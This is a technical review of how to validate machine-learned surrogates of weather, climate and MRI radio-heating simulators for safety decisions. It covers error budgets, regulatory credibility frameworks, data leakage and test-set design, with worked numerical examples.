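# Validating machine-learned surrogates of weather, climate and electromagnetic simulations for safety decisions

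## Simulators, surrogates and safety assessment

A numerical simulator is a program that solves physical equations, usually by dividing space into cells and time into steps. Meteorologists use simulators to forecast the weather, climate scientists to study how the atmosphere behaves over decades, and engineers to find out where radio waves go when they meet an antenna or a human head. A machine-learned surrogate is a statistical model, now nearly always a neural network, that learns to reproduce a simulator's output with a small fraction of the computation. Climate scientists call it an emulator. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts already runs two surrogates every day alongside its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). When people's safety depends on a surrogate's output, someone has to show that the surrogate is good enough for the decision being made, and a low average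 error is not sufficient evidence of that.

### What the simulators compute, and for whom

A weather simulator stores temperature, wind, humidity and pressure for every cell of a global grid. It uses the equations of fluid motion, heat and moisture to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches day ten or fifteen. Approximate formulas represent clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. Observations never cover the whole atmosphere at once, so forecast centres estimate the starting state through data assimilation, which combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result, called an analysis, starts the next forecast. Because small errors in the starting state grow, centres run an ensemble of forecasts of the same case with slight variations. The spread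 of the ensemble indicates the uncertainty.

A heat warning is a typical decision at the end of this chain. A public agency must decide days ahead whether to warn people, based on the forecast probability that the temperature will pass some threshold. The summer of 2026 was the warmest on record in western Europe, and ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* describes a heatwave in late June that broke all-time records in several central and northern countries. The most important warnings can be for temperatures never before recorded in the area.

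Climate models solve much the same equations as weather models, but on a coarser grid and over decades. Their users ask how often and how hard it rains for a given sea surface temperature, carbon dioxide level and amount of incoming sunlight, rather than whether it will rain on a particular day. For example, engineers may have to size a dam's spillway for a rainstorm that comes about once in 10,000 years, while rain gauge records seldom go back much more than a century. A climate model can simulate the missing years if somebody can pay for the computing.

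Solvers for Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, work at smaller scales. A common method places the field components on a staggered grid and updates the electric and magnetic parts in turn, over tiny time steps, until the fields settle into a steady oscillation. *Personalized local SAR prediction for parallel transmit neuroimaging at 7T* (Brink, Yousefi and colleagues, 2022) used this method to simulate heads inside an MRI scanner, with a 2 mm grid, a frequency of 300 MHz and textbook electrical properties for each tissue. Such simulations help decide how much radio power the scanner may transmit. Tissue turns the power into heat, so regulators limit the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power absorbed per kilogram. In a scanner's normal operating mode, the average over the head may reach at most 3.2 W/kg, according to *Feasibility study of subject‐specific, brain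 specific‐absorption‐rate maps retrieved from MRI data*. Scanners with several transmit channels can also concentrate power in one small piece of tissue. Nobody can measure that local peak during a scan, so safety checks have to rely on a simulated value.

### Why speed tempts people to switch

Brink and colleagues needed about 25 minutes of computing per head, but a patient can move in a second. In *Using U‐Nets to Predict the Effects of Head Motion*, Blanter, Plumley and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to update the local SAR map after such a movement. It took 16 milliseconds per slice, or roughly two seconds for the 136 slices of a head. In weather, ECMWF reports that its machine-learned ensemble of 51 forecasts runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. In climate, the emulator in *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues,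 2024) simulates about 1,500 years in a day, so the dam engineer's 10,000 years would take about a week.

These ratios slightly overstate the surrogates' advantage, though it is still very large. ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble has a resolution of 31 km, against 9 km for its physics-based one, so some of the saving comes from a coarser grid. NOAA, the US weather agency, says its new AI model makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing its conventional model needs, but TechSpot reports that the agency's energy figures leave out the training.

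This gain also affects safety. Blanter and colleagues found that, without a way to track the patient's head, a scanner could underestimate peak local SAR by a factor of up to 2.14. Covering that error with a safety margin reduced imaging performance to as little as 21% of the maximum. With their network, the worst underestimate fell to a factor of 1.3 and performance stayed above 68%. Rejecting a surrogate can therefore also harm patients, by leaving them with poorer images.

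### How a surrogate learns

The makers of a simulator start from equations. The makers of a surrogate usually start from examples, as Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, point out. They collect pairs of inputs x and outputs y, often by running the simulator many times. They choose a network f with adjustable parameters θ. Then an optimiser changes θ, a little at a time, to shrink a loss function that scores the misfit. The usual choice is the mean squared error:

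L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Some pairs stay out of training, and the error on this test set estimates how the network will do on new cases.

*Physical knowledge improves prediction of EM Fields* (Dulny, Jabbarigargari and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts the electric and magnetic fields at each point in an MRI scanner. Its inputs were the positions, phases and amplitudes of the coils, plus the density and electrical properties of every point in space. The network was trained on 19 simulations and tested on five. Over the whole volume, it explained 31% of the variance in the electric field. Inside the test body, the only region where tissue absorbs power, its mean squared error was 627, against 507 for a rule that predicts zero everywhere. The overall score did not reveal this failure in the region that matters for safety. Adding one physical law to the loss function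 (magnetic fields have no sources or sinks) reduced the error inside the body to 276. These figures are rough because there were only five test cases, but the difference between the two regions is clear.

The choice of loss function has a consequence that runs through weather and climate work. If several outcomes are possible for the same input, the single number a that minimises the expected squared error is their average, because

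E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

and only the last term depends on a. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, with even odds, and leave the other dry. A forecast of 20 mm for both has a squared error of 400 at each. A forecast that commits to one town is perfect half the time and off by 40 mm at both towns the other half, for an average of 800. Training therefore pushes the network toward 20 mm in both places, an outcome that will never happen.

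Small weather features are the most likely to be smoothed out of a forecast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a feature as a wave of amplitude A with ℓ cycles around the globe, and shows that misplacing it by an angle Δθ gives a mean squared error of A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)], while leaving it out gives A²/2. For a thunderstorm system with ℓ = 200, a 50 km displacement gives an error of almost exactly A², so when the position is uncertain, a network trained to minimize this error can do better by predicting no storm. For a planetary wave with ℓ = 5, the same displacement gives an error of less than a thousandth of A², so the wave remains in the forecast. This smoothing is one reason averaged forecasts look poor on extremes.

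### The main kinds of surrogate

Direct regression is the simplest kind: a network maps inputs to the wanted output in one go, as in both MRI examples above.

A neural operator maps one function to another, such as the material properties at every point in space to the electric field at every point. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) identifies its distinguishing property as the ability to work across different grids for the same underlying function. This ability does not add detail missing from the training data. *Anisotropic Maxwell neural operator for rapid parametric full-wave modelling* (2026) applies the idea to the radio heating of fusion plasma, and penalises the network during training when its fields violate Maxwell's equations. The test used two plasma settings within the range used in training, so it does not show how the network performs outside that range.

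Step-by-step models dominate machine-learned weather forecasting. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and the forecaster feeds each prediction back in as the next input, a procedure called a rollout. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet work this way, and *HealDA* (2026) stresses that they all still need a conventional analysis to start from. Rollouts can be very long. ACE2's developers trained it to predict only two six-hour steps ahead. A low training error over two steps could not guarantee long-term stability, but they saw no drift when they ran the model for 1,000 years, about 1.5 million steps.

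Generative ensemble models answer the averaging problem by producing many different sharp forecasts. Diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, start from random noise and remove it bit by bit until a weather map emerges, which takes many calls to the network for each forecast step. ECMWF's ensemble surrogate, AIFS ENS, needs far fewer calls. Its makers trained it on a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score. For ensemble members X and X′ and an observed value y the score is

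E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

and lower is better. Take the two towns again. For either town, an ensemble with half its members at 40 mm and half at zero scores 20 − 10 = 10. A forecast of 20 mm from every member scores 20. The loss now favours the honest spread.

Hybrid models keep a physical core. In Google's NeuralGCM, a conventional solver computes the motion of the air and a neural network represents the processes that the grid cannot resolve. A physical core does not guarantee stability. Watt-Meyer and colleagues noted in 2024 that about a third of NeuralGCM's simulations had become unstable before reaching 30 years. NOAA also uses "hybrid" for an ensemble that pools forecasts from AI models and physics-based ones.

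### Three gaps to keep apart

Write s for the surrogate's answer, m for the simulator's and r for what happens in reality. Then

s − r = (s − m) + (m − r)

A validator has to distinguish three errors: the surrogate's relative to the simulator, the simulator's relative to reality, and the surrogate's relative to reality. The first two can add up or partly cancel, depending on their signs. Suppose the true peak SAR in a patient is 10 W/kg, the simulator gives 9, and the surrogate comes out 10% below the simulator at 8.1. The surrogate then underestimates the true value by 19%, which is the dangerous direction. If the simulator had given 11, the same surrogate would have produced 9.9, only 1% below the true value, but the errors might not cancel for the next patient.

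Published tests often cover only the gap between surrogate and simulator or only the gap between simulator and reality. Blanter and colleagues used simulated data throughout and assumed that the simulator had the right body model for the patient. Their factor of 1.3 therefore allows for the surrogate's difference from the simulator, and a hospital would need a further allowance for the simulator's difference from the patient. Brink and colleagues compared simulated and measured magnetic fields in volunteers' heads and found that they agreed closely. This is good but indirect evidence, since heating depends on the electric field, which no scanner can measure.

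In the ACE2 study, Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained the same emulator design twice, once on output from SHiELD, a physics-based atmospheric model with cells about 100 km wide, and once on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Each emulator then simulated 2001 to 2010, a period excluded from training. Each matched its own training source much more closely than the two sources matched each other. The SHiELD-trained emulator's errors in the ten-year mean climate were typically 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between two runs of SHiELD. Comparing that emulator with SHiELD alone would have shown close agreement without revealing any bias the two share.

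In their count of tropical cyclones, the ERA5-trained emulator produced about 28% more than ERA5, and SHiELD about 69% more. The emulator's count was closer to ERA5's, but ERA5 at this coarse resolution misses many storms, and the authors think SHiELD's higher count may be closer to the true one.

### When there is no simulator behind the surrogate

ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ECMWF made it by running one fixed version of its forecasting system at 31 km resolution over the period since 1940, repeatedly correcting the result with observations from the time. Most weather surrogates are trained on ERA5, with the reanalysis at one time as input and the reanalysis some hours later as the target.

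No program computes the step from one ERA5 state to the next. ECMWF's model, started from an ERA5 state and run for six hours, will not reproduce the next one, because the reanalysis has taken in new observations in between. So a surrogate trained on ERA5 has no simulator whose output it ought to match. The physics-based forecast is a competing prediction, and a disagreement between the two does not show which is wrong. In the equation above, m now stands for the reanalysis, and the gap between reanalysis and reality differs from one variable to another. Observations keep ERA5's temperatures and winds fairly close to the truth but do not constrain its surface rainfall, which has sizeable biases against gauges and satellites, as Watt-Meyer and colleagues warn. Rain is the one variable that matters to the dam engineer. Training cannot correct these biases, because it has no information about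 the errors in the analyses, as *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) notes.

The reference data also differ between models and change over time. According to its documentation, ECMWF trained its single-forecast model on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on operational analyses from 2016 to 2023, which came from a different version of the system. Germany's weather service trains its own model, *AICON* (2026), on a reanalysis made with a different physical model and assimilation scheme. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announces a successor to ERA5 at 14 km, with the first data due towards the end of 2027. A validation report that says only "agrees with reanalysis" therefore doesn't identify the data used for comparison. The remedy is to compare directly with observations, as *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven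 Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) does with weather stations, at least in places that have them.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguished verification from validation long before neural networks. Jakeman and colleagues summarise verification as checking that one is "solving the equations correctly" and validation as checking that one is "solving the correct equations". Verifying a surrogate includes comparing it with its simulator. They consider a single test-set error insufficient for verification, and want developers also to report how the error changes with the amount of training data and the optimiser's random starting point. Validation compares the model with independent observations of the real system. For a surrogate trained on reanalysis, comparison with held-out reanalysis tests how well it has learned the reanalysis, but only observations left out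 of the reanalysis give an independent test against the weather.

Machine-learning practitioners confusingly call the data they use for tuning a network the "validation set". Blanter and colleagues, for example, trained on three computer models of human bodies, used a fourth, Duke, for "validation" and tested on a fifth, Billie. They had not yet validated anything in the engineer's sense, because all five bodies existed only in the simulator.

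Validation in that sense is always for a particular purpose. ACE2 reproduces the average climate of 2001 to 2010 very well when given the observed sea temperatures, which may be enough for a question about that decade. But its developers do not expect it to respond correctly to a doubling of carbon dioxide.

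## Defining the decision and the error it can tolerate

Whether a 4% error is acceptable depends on the decision it affects, so validators begin by writing that decision down. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a scheme for this, V&V 40, in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in its 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. ASME wrote V&V 40 for medical devices but considers it general enough for other disciplines, so a dam engineer or a weather agency can use it too.

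### The question, the context of use and the output that matters

The scheme starts with a question of interest. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar, advises asking about the real world rather than the model, and asking something narrower than "Is the device safe?" One of his examples is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst loading engineers expect. The context of use comes next and states what the model computes, where its inputs come from and what other evidence will help answer the question.

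For a network that predicts radio heating in an MRI scanner, a manufacturer might write: "In adult head scans at 7 tesla with this coil, the network predicts peak local SAR, averaged over 10 grams, after each head movement. The scanner cuts its power when the prediction passes a threshold. No other check on local SAR runs during the scan." A validator can test against every part of this statement. It excludes children and other coils, and its last sentence means that nothing else will catch a bad prediction.

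The network outputs the whole map, but the quantity of interest here is the map's single highest value. A good overall score can hide a failure in the quantity the decision depends on, as it did in the test by Dulny and colleagues. For the dam engineer, that quantity is the daily rainfall over one basin that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year. For a heat warning it is a probability, so a surrogate with accurate average temperatures may still be unfit for issuing warnings.

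In their recommendations for scientific machine learning, Jakeman and colleagues distinguish quantities of interest for risk assessment from those for design. A risk assessment adds up outcomes over all the conditions that might occur, so the surrogate must be accurate across all of them, including rare and harmful ones. In a design search, it needs to be accurate mainly near the designs being evaluated.

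### Four domains

Jakeman and colleagues also want developers to specify four sets of conditions, or domains, separately. The verification domain covers the conditions in which developers check the surrogate against the simulator or a known solution. The calibration domain covers the data they use to fit the model. The validation domain covers the conditions for which they have independent measurements, and the application domain covers the conditions in which people will use the model.

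The verification, validation and application domains often differ more than a single test score suggests. Blanter and colleagues' all-simulated study, for instance, had a verification domain but no validation domain. A hospital's application domain is every patient who might be scanned, including those with a tumour or a metal implant. The dam engineer cannot close the gap between the validation and application domains because the gauge records are too short, so confidence has to come from physical reasoning and a wider margin.

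Minimum and maximum values alone do not adequately describe a domain. If the training set contains only small heads near the left side of the coil and large heads in the centre, a large head near the left side is within the ranges for both size and position, but the training set has no example of it.

### Grading the risk

V&V 40 defines model risk as the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that then causes harm. It combines model influence, which is the weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm that follows if the decision is wrong. In the FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024), Pathmanathan stressed that assessors should judge consequence independently of the model, considering only what would happen if people answered the question of interest wrongly. A developer's confidence in a network is therefore no reason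 to lower the consequence grade.

The three decisions from earlier might come out like this:

| Decision | Influence of the surrogate | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner sets its power from predicted peak SAR, with no other check | High | High: tissue damage |
| An engineer sizes a spillway using an emulator, gauge records and a conventional climate model | Medium | Very high: a dam failure |
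| A forecaster issues heat warnings using a surrogate and a physics-based ensemble | Low to medium | High: deaths without a warning |

The grade then determines how much evidence to collect. Pathmanathan gives three example levels of rigour for laboratory tests: one sample, several samples but too few for statistics, or a statistically relevant number. If these levels were applied to patients, the single held-out body in Blanter and colleagues' study would be at the lowest, which is hard to defend for the first row of the table.

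The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan what evidence they will gather, justify the plan and discuss it with the agency before carrying it out. Its guidance allows manufacturers to argue afterwards that results are good enough despite missing a goal, but a written plan at least lets a reviewer see that a goal had been set.

### How the surrogate's role changes the burden of proof

A surrogate that replaces the simulator needs the most evidence, because no simulator run backs up any individual prediction. The SAR network is of this kind. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) calls the error a surrogate adds "code/interpolation uncertainty" and notes that it disappears when engineers run the full model. Without that run, the validator has to bound the error across the whole application domain.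 At the webinar, an FDA reviewer said that supporting a device in the highest risk class with computational models alone was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice, because the model's influence would be at its maximum.

In screening, the surrogate makes predictions for many cases, and the simulator is run only on those that look dangerous. Suppose 50 of 10,000 combinations of coil, implant and position exceed the limit, and the 500 with the highest predictions go to the simulator. Large errors in the predicted values do not matter as long as all 50 are among the 500. The validator must therefore estimate how many dangerous cases the surrogate misses, which requires running the simulator on some of the other 9,500.

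When a surrogate is used to screen for the best option, the selected option's prediction tends to be too favorable. Suppose a scanner chooses the pulse with the lowest predicted SAR from 1,000 candidates, and the surrogate's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 W/kg. If all the pulses really heated tissue equally, the chosen pulse's prediction would be about 1 W/kg too low on average, because the lowest prediction would be the one with the largest underestimate. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove that for well-behaved errors this bias is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the size of the errors and N is the number of candidates. Here that is 1.6 W/kg. They study searches for materials and other designs, but their theorems carry over to safety limits with the signs reversed.

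Searching with a surrogate also amplifies rare errors. If the surrogate badly underestimates a fraction p of all pulses, the chance that a search over N candidates chooses one of them can be as high as N × p. With 1,000 candidates, one bad pulse in 10,000 can become a 10% risk. To test for this, a validator can repeatedly draw a fresh pool of candidates, let the surrogate choose one, and run the simulator on it. After 300 rounds without a failure, the validator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, which covered 432 surrogate fits, a statistic from such checks had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with actual search performance. The correlation for R², the usual measure of accuracy, was as low as 0.33.

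A surrogate needs less validation when it only suggests which simulator runs to do next. Ma and Zhao show that if every certified conclusion rests on true evaluations, a bad surrogate can waste computing time but cannot invalidate the conclusion. In practice, though, a bad surrogate can still distort estimates of rare events. Analysts often simulate dangerous-looking conditions more frequently than they occur, then weight each run to correct for this. Suppose the surrogate wrongly marks one type of storm as harmless, so the analyst draws it with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run instead of its true 1 in 100. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs will never include that storm, in which case the estimate omits its contribution and the calculated error bar does not reflect the omission. Setting a minimum sampling rate for every type of storm prevents this.

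Finally, a surrogate may advise a person. The FDA would generally rate its influence lower when a clinician also uses other information. The lower rating is justified only if the other information is independent of the surrogate and people use it. A physics-based forecast offers less protection than it appears to if it starts from the same faulty analysis as the surrogate. If a busy forecaster follows the surrogate nearly every time, its influence is high whatever the stated context of use. A validator can check this by recording how often people overrule the surrogate, particularly when it is wrong.

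### What the standards cover in 2026

The FDA's guidance covers physics-based and other first-principles models but, according to the agency's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* page, not standalone machine-learning models. Pathmanathan's slides classify a network trained on the results of a first-principles model as a "hybrid" method, for which the guidance covers only the first-principles components. For the SAR network, it therefore covers the solver for Maxwell's equations but not the network itself. FDA staff advised manufacturers to assess the two parts separately as far as possible, use other agency resources for the learned part, and bring questions to the agency early. This leaves the manufacturer to work out how the errors in the two parts combine.

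ASME set up its VVUQ 70 subcommittee to write standards for machine learning. The subcommittee has since shifted its priority to a framework for assessing credibility, as its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes in Kaizer (2025), *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. Kaizer's proposal covers only models that predict physical values, which would include surrogates. It bases credibility on whether someone can reasonably demonstrate each of a set of axioms that must hold for a credible model. It also treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which people know more than they could learn from the data alone.

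As far as ASME's pages show, this work has not yet produced a standard. ASME's *Digital Engineering* page lists the VVUQ 70 standard as upcoming, dated "20XX", and ASME's symposium programme (2026) still includes the subcommittee in its meeting schedule. ASME has published an official worked example of V&V 40, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), but it concerns a simulated mechanical test of a knee implant component.

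No regulator appears to have issued a rule specifically for simulator surrogates, but there are drafts on machine learning more broadly. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) applies the ideas of context of use and model risk to evidence about drugs. It was still a nonbinding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum drafted a *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) for devices that use machine learning in whole or in part, such as a scanner with a built-in SAR network. ISO (2026), the international standards body, has a draft on applying its existing risk-management process to such devices without changing the requirements.

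### A worked error budget

V&V 40 is not a quantitative method, so validators have to calculate the tolerable error themselves. Take an invented case with a safety limit of 10 units. Measurements indicate that the true value t may exceed the simulator's value m by up to 20%. Comparisons on cases kept out of training indicate that the surrogate's value s may fall up to 15% below the simulator's. Errors in the other direction waste performance but do not endanger anyone, so the budget ignores them. Then

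t ≤ 1.2 m and m ≤ s / 0.85

and therefore

t ≤ (1.2 / 0.85) s ≈ 1.41 s

To keep t at or below 10, the prediction must satisfy

s ≤ 10 × 0.85 / 1.2 ≈ 7.1

The exact threshold is 7.083, and software should round it down, because a prediction of 7.1 would allow a true value of 10.02. A common mistake is to correct for a 15% shortfall by multiplying the prediction by 1.15. The correct step is to divide by 0.85, which raises the prediction by 17.6%. Multiplying by 1.15 would put the threshold at 7.25 and allow a true value of 10.2.

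With the simulator alone, the threshold would be 10 / 1.2 = 8.3, so predictions between 7.1 and 8.3 are worth rerunning on the simulator if there is time. The same calculation can set the surrogate's error tolerance before anyone trains a network. If the scanner needs predictions of up to 7.5 to make useful images, the surrogate may fall at most 10% below the simulator, because 10 × 0.90 / 1.2 = 7.5. If it needs 8.5, even a perfect surrogate would not help, and the money should go into a better simulator.

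If each margin fails in at most 5% of cases, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, it is at most 9.75%. Multiplying the rates to get 0.25% would be wrong, because that is the chance that two independent failures happen together, and one failure can be enough to breach the limit. Suppose the surrogate is 25% below the simulator, so its margin fails, and the true value is 10% above the simulator, so that margin holds. A prediction of 7.08 then corresponds to a true value of 10.4, which breaches the limit. With the same surrogate error and a perfect simulator, the true value would be 9.4, so a failed margin does not always lead to a breach.

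A validator who wants at most 5% of cases overall to fall outside the margins must divide that 5% between the simulator and the surrogate, for example 4% and 1%. Simulator runs are easier to obtain than measurements on people, so the validator can usually hold the surrogate to the stricter rate. The simulator's share may be hard to support, because even if a dozen measured volunteers all fall within the 20% margin, that shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of similar people fall outside it.

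The 10% is also an average over all cases, whereas the decision is sensitive to error only near the threshold. If one patient in five has a prediction close to 7.1, and all the failures are in that group, half of those patients have lost the protection of at least one margin. A validator should count failures separately among cases near the threshold.

Engineers sometimes combine errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total than adding them. In the invented case, 20% and 15% would combine to 25%, for a threshold of 8.0. At that threshold, a patient for whom both margins are fully used up would receive 11.3 units. The rule suits independent errors that are as likely to be high as low, so it does not suit a surrogate that consistently underestimates peaks. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) used it in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based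 Surrogate Model Predictions*, a study of airflow over a wing section, to add a surrogate term to ASME's formula for validation uncertainty. They estimated that term from the spread of predictions over 100 runs of the network, which would not reveal an error common to all the runs.

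## Splitting the data and detecting overfitting

An error budget must include how far the surrogate's predictions can fall below the simulator's, such as the 15% in the invented case above. Developers get that figure from cases they kept out of training, so it depends on how they chose those cases. A surrogate overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data instead of the relationship underlying the data. Testing reveals this only if the test cases do not share those peculiarities.

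### Holding out whole patients, years or storms

Suppose a developer simulates 20 heads in an MRI scanner, cuts each into 136 slices and puts a random fifth of the 2,720 slices into the test set. Nearly every test slice then has a neighbour from the same head, a few millimetres away, in the training set. The network can score well by memorising each head and interpolating between its slices, so the test does not measure how well it predicts for new heads, which is what a hospital needs. This problem is called data leakage, meaning that information unavailable in real use reaches the model during development. The developer can prevent it by splitting the data by independent unit, here the patient, so that all of one patient's slices are in the same set.

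The way data is split can change a model's score substantially. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a biomechanics study whose score fell from 0.91 to 0.66 when the researchers held out whole participants instead of random time windows. In the pipeline data, two pressure recordings at the same flow rates resemble each other more than two recordings taken seconds apart at different flow rates, so each flow condition counts as one independent unit, however many recordings it has.

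A random split can leak information about the test data without anyone noticing. The models in *RainCheck* (2026) predict whether it will rain the next day at weather stations in Bangladesh. Under a random split, a model that had calendar information but no recent weather scored 0.889, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On later years kept out of training, no model scored above 0.879, including those that used the previous week's rain. A random split leaves other stations' records for the same day in the training set, and these can reveal the answer because rain tends to fall on many stations at once.

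Leakage can also change which model looks best. *Refnd* (2026) compares a neural network with a linear model for predicting how well small proteins kill microbes. Under a random split, the network did better, with a correlation of 0.664 against 0.599. When closely related proteins were kept on the same side of the split, the linear model did slightly better. A flexible model can memorise more, so it can gain more from a leak.

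The right unit to hold out depends on what the surrogate will be used to predict. To test it on a new coil, the developer must hold out coils, because holding out patients is not enough. Weather on neighbouring days is related, and sea temperature anomalies last for months, so weather and climate developers hold out blocks of years. ACE2's developers trained their ERA5 emulator on 1940–1995 and most years from 2011 on, tuned it on 1996–2000 and kept 2001–2010 for testing, according to *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026). A random split can sometimes be valid, according to *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026). If a hospital only wanted to fill in missing slices for patients it had already simulated, splitting by slice would be the correct test.

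Even with a good split, data preparation can leak information about the test cases into training. Developers usually rescale each input by its mean and spread, which causes a leak if they compute these from the whole dataset. Test periods can also accidentally overlap with training periods. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, a comparison of AI climate models, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) disclose that one model, DLESyM, was trained on data up to June 2016, although the shared test period began in January 2015.

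### Counting independent cases

A correct split often leaves few independent cases, even when it leaves thousands of samples. Suppose the test set has k cases with m samples each, and the errors of two samples from the same case have correlation ρ. Each error then has a part that the whole case shares, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to the sample, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The average over all km samples has variance

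ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km)

Adding samples per case shrinks only the second term. The effective sample size is the number of fully independent samples that would give the same variance:

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test set has five heads with 136 slices each, and errors in slices from the same head have a correlation ρ of 0.8. The 680 slices are then equivalent to 680/109, or about 6.2, independent ones. Even infinitely many slices from these five heads would be equivalent to only 5/0.8 = 6.25. If the slice errors have a standard deviation of 10%, the average error has a standard error of 4%, whereas treating the slices as independent would give 0.4%. After allowing for estimating the spread from only five heads, the 95% interval is about ±11 percentage points, compared with ±0.75 if the slices are treated as independent.

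The difference between counting slices and counting patients is larger for rare failures. If none of the 680 slices contains a dangerous underestimate, a validator who counts slices will conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.44% of slices do. But the decision concerns patients, and from five patients without a failure the validator can conclude with the same confidence only that the failure rate among patients is below about 45%. Showing that it is below 5% requires 59 patients without a failure.

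Time series behave the same way. Suppose a surrogate's temperature errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decays exponentially with the time between them. If r is the correlation between neighbouring values, the effective sample size of n values is roughly n(1 − r)/(1 + r), so 365 daily values are equivalent to about 41 independent ones. Storing the errors every six hours gives 1,460 values, but the correlation between neighbours rises to 0.946, so the effective sample size is still about 41.

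### Keeping the test set out of model selection

Besides fitting the parameters, developers make other choices, such as the size of the network, when to stop training and which random starting point to keep. If they base these choices on the test error, the test set becomes part of training. The chosen version then looks better than it is, as does the scanner pulse chosen for its low predicted SAR. If the test errors of 20 equally good versions vary by luck with a standard deviation of 5%, the best will look about 9% better than it really is. Developers therefore need one set for training, another for selection (machine learning's "validation set") and a third for a single final test.

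The 2024 paper on *ACE2-SOM*, an emulator that learns how climate responds to different carbon dioxide levels, gives a good example of the three-way split. For each of three carbon dioxide levels, the developers trained on 40 simulated years, used another 10 for selection and kept separate simulations for testing. After each pass through the training data, they checked the emulator's climate with 24 five-year simulations. Its skill usually peaked before the 15th pass, though the training loss had sometimes not levelled off by the 30th. They then kept the best of four random starting points. Because the selection years were used for so many choices, a fair estimate of the emulator's skill has to come from the separate simulations.

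If a surrogate fails its final test and its developers fix it, they need new cases for the next test, because reusing the old ones would mean selecting on the test set. Where a simulator exists, they can run it to produce new cases. Developers of a surrogate trained on reanalysis can't do this and may have to wait for new weather.

### Comparing accuracy with a simple model

A surrogate's test error is hard to interpret without a much simpler model's score on the same test. ClimateBench (2022) tests how well emulators predict a climate model's yearly maps of temperature and rainfall from emissions. The test set covers 2080–2100 in a middle emissions scenario, and the training set includes lower and higher scenarios. Deep networks held the best published scores until Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*,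 tried a method that climate scientists have used for decades. It fits one straight line from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions to global temperature, then another at each grid cell from global temperature to the local variable. An earlier comparison had given this method an unfair advantage by supplying the true global temperatures.

The linear method has about 28,000 parameters, against 108 million for ClimaX, the leading network. It still had the lowest error on regional maps for three of the four variables:

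| Variable | Linear method | Best deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | 0.0786 | 0.085 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| Heavy rainfall (90th percentile) | 2.25 | 2.61 |
| Daily temperature range | 8.02 | 6.69 |

The errors are normalised, so figures can be compared only within a row. If global averages and combined scores count as much as the maps, the linear method and ClimaX each have the lower error in six of twelve comparisons.

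Lütjens and colleagues traced part of the result to chance. Each ClimateBench target was an average of only three simulations, too few to cancel out natural fluctuations that last decades. A flexible network can fit these fluctuations as though emissions had caused them. To test this, they used a different climate model with 50 simulations per scenario, trained both methods on averages of n simulations and scored them against the average of all 50. For rainfall, the linear method had the lower error at n = 3, the two were level at about n = 6, and the network had the lower error beyond that. At n = 50 the errors were 0.0785 mm/day for the linear method and 0.0748 for the network. For temperature, the linear method had the lower error at every n. They stopped training the network when its test error stopped improving, which gave it a slight advantage, so its 5% lead on rainfall may be slightly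 overstated.

The benchmarks have changed since these results. Later work on the original data, such as *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025), sets aside one whole scenario for model selection and another for testing. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the benchmark more thoroughly, opens it to conventional climate models and reserves all observations from 2015 onward for testing. Reanalysis counts as observation, so emulators may train on ERA5 only through 2014. Each model must supply at least three simulations, and preferably ten.

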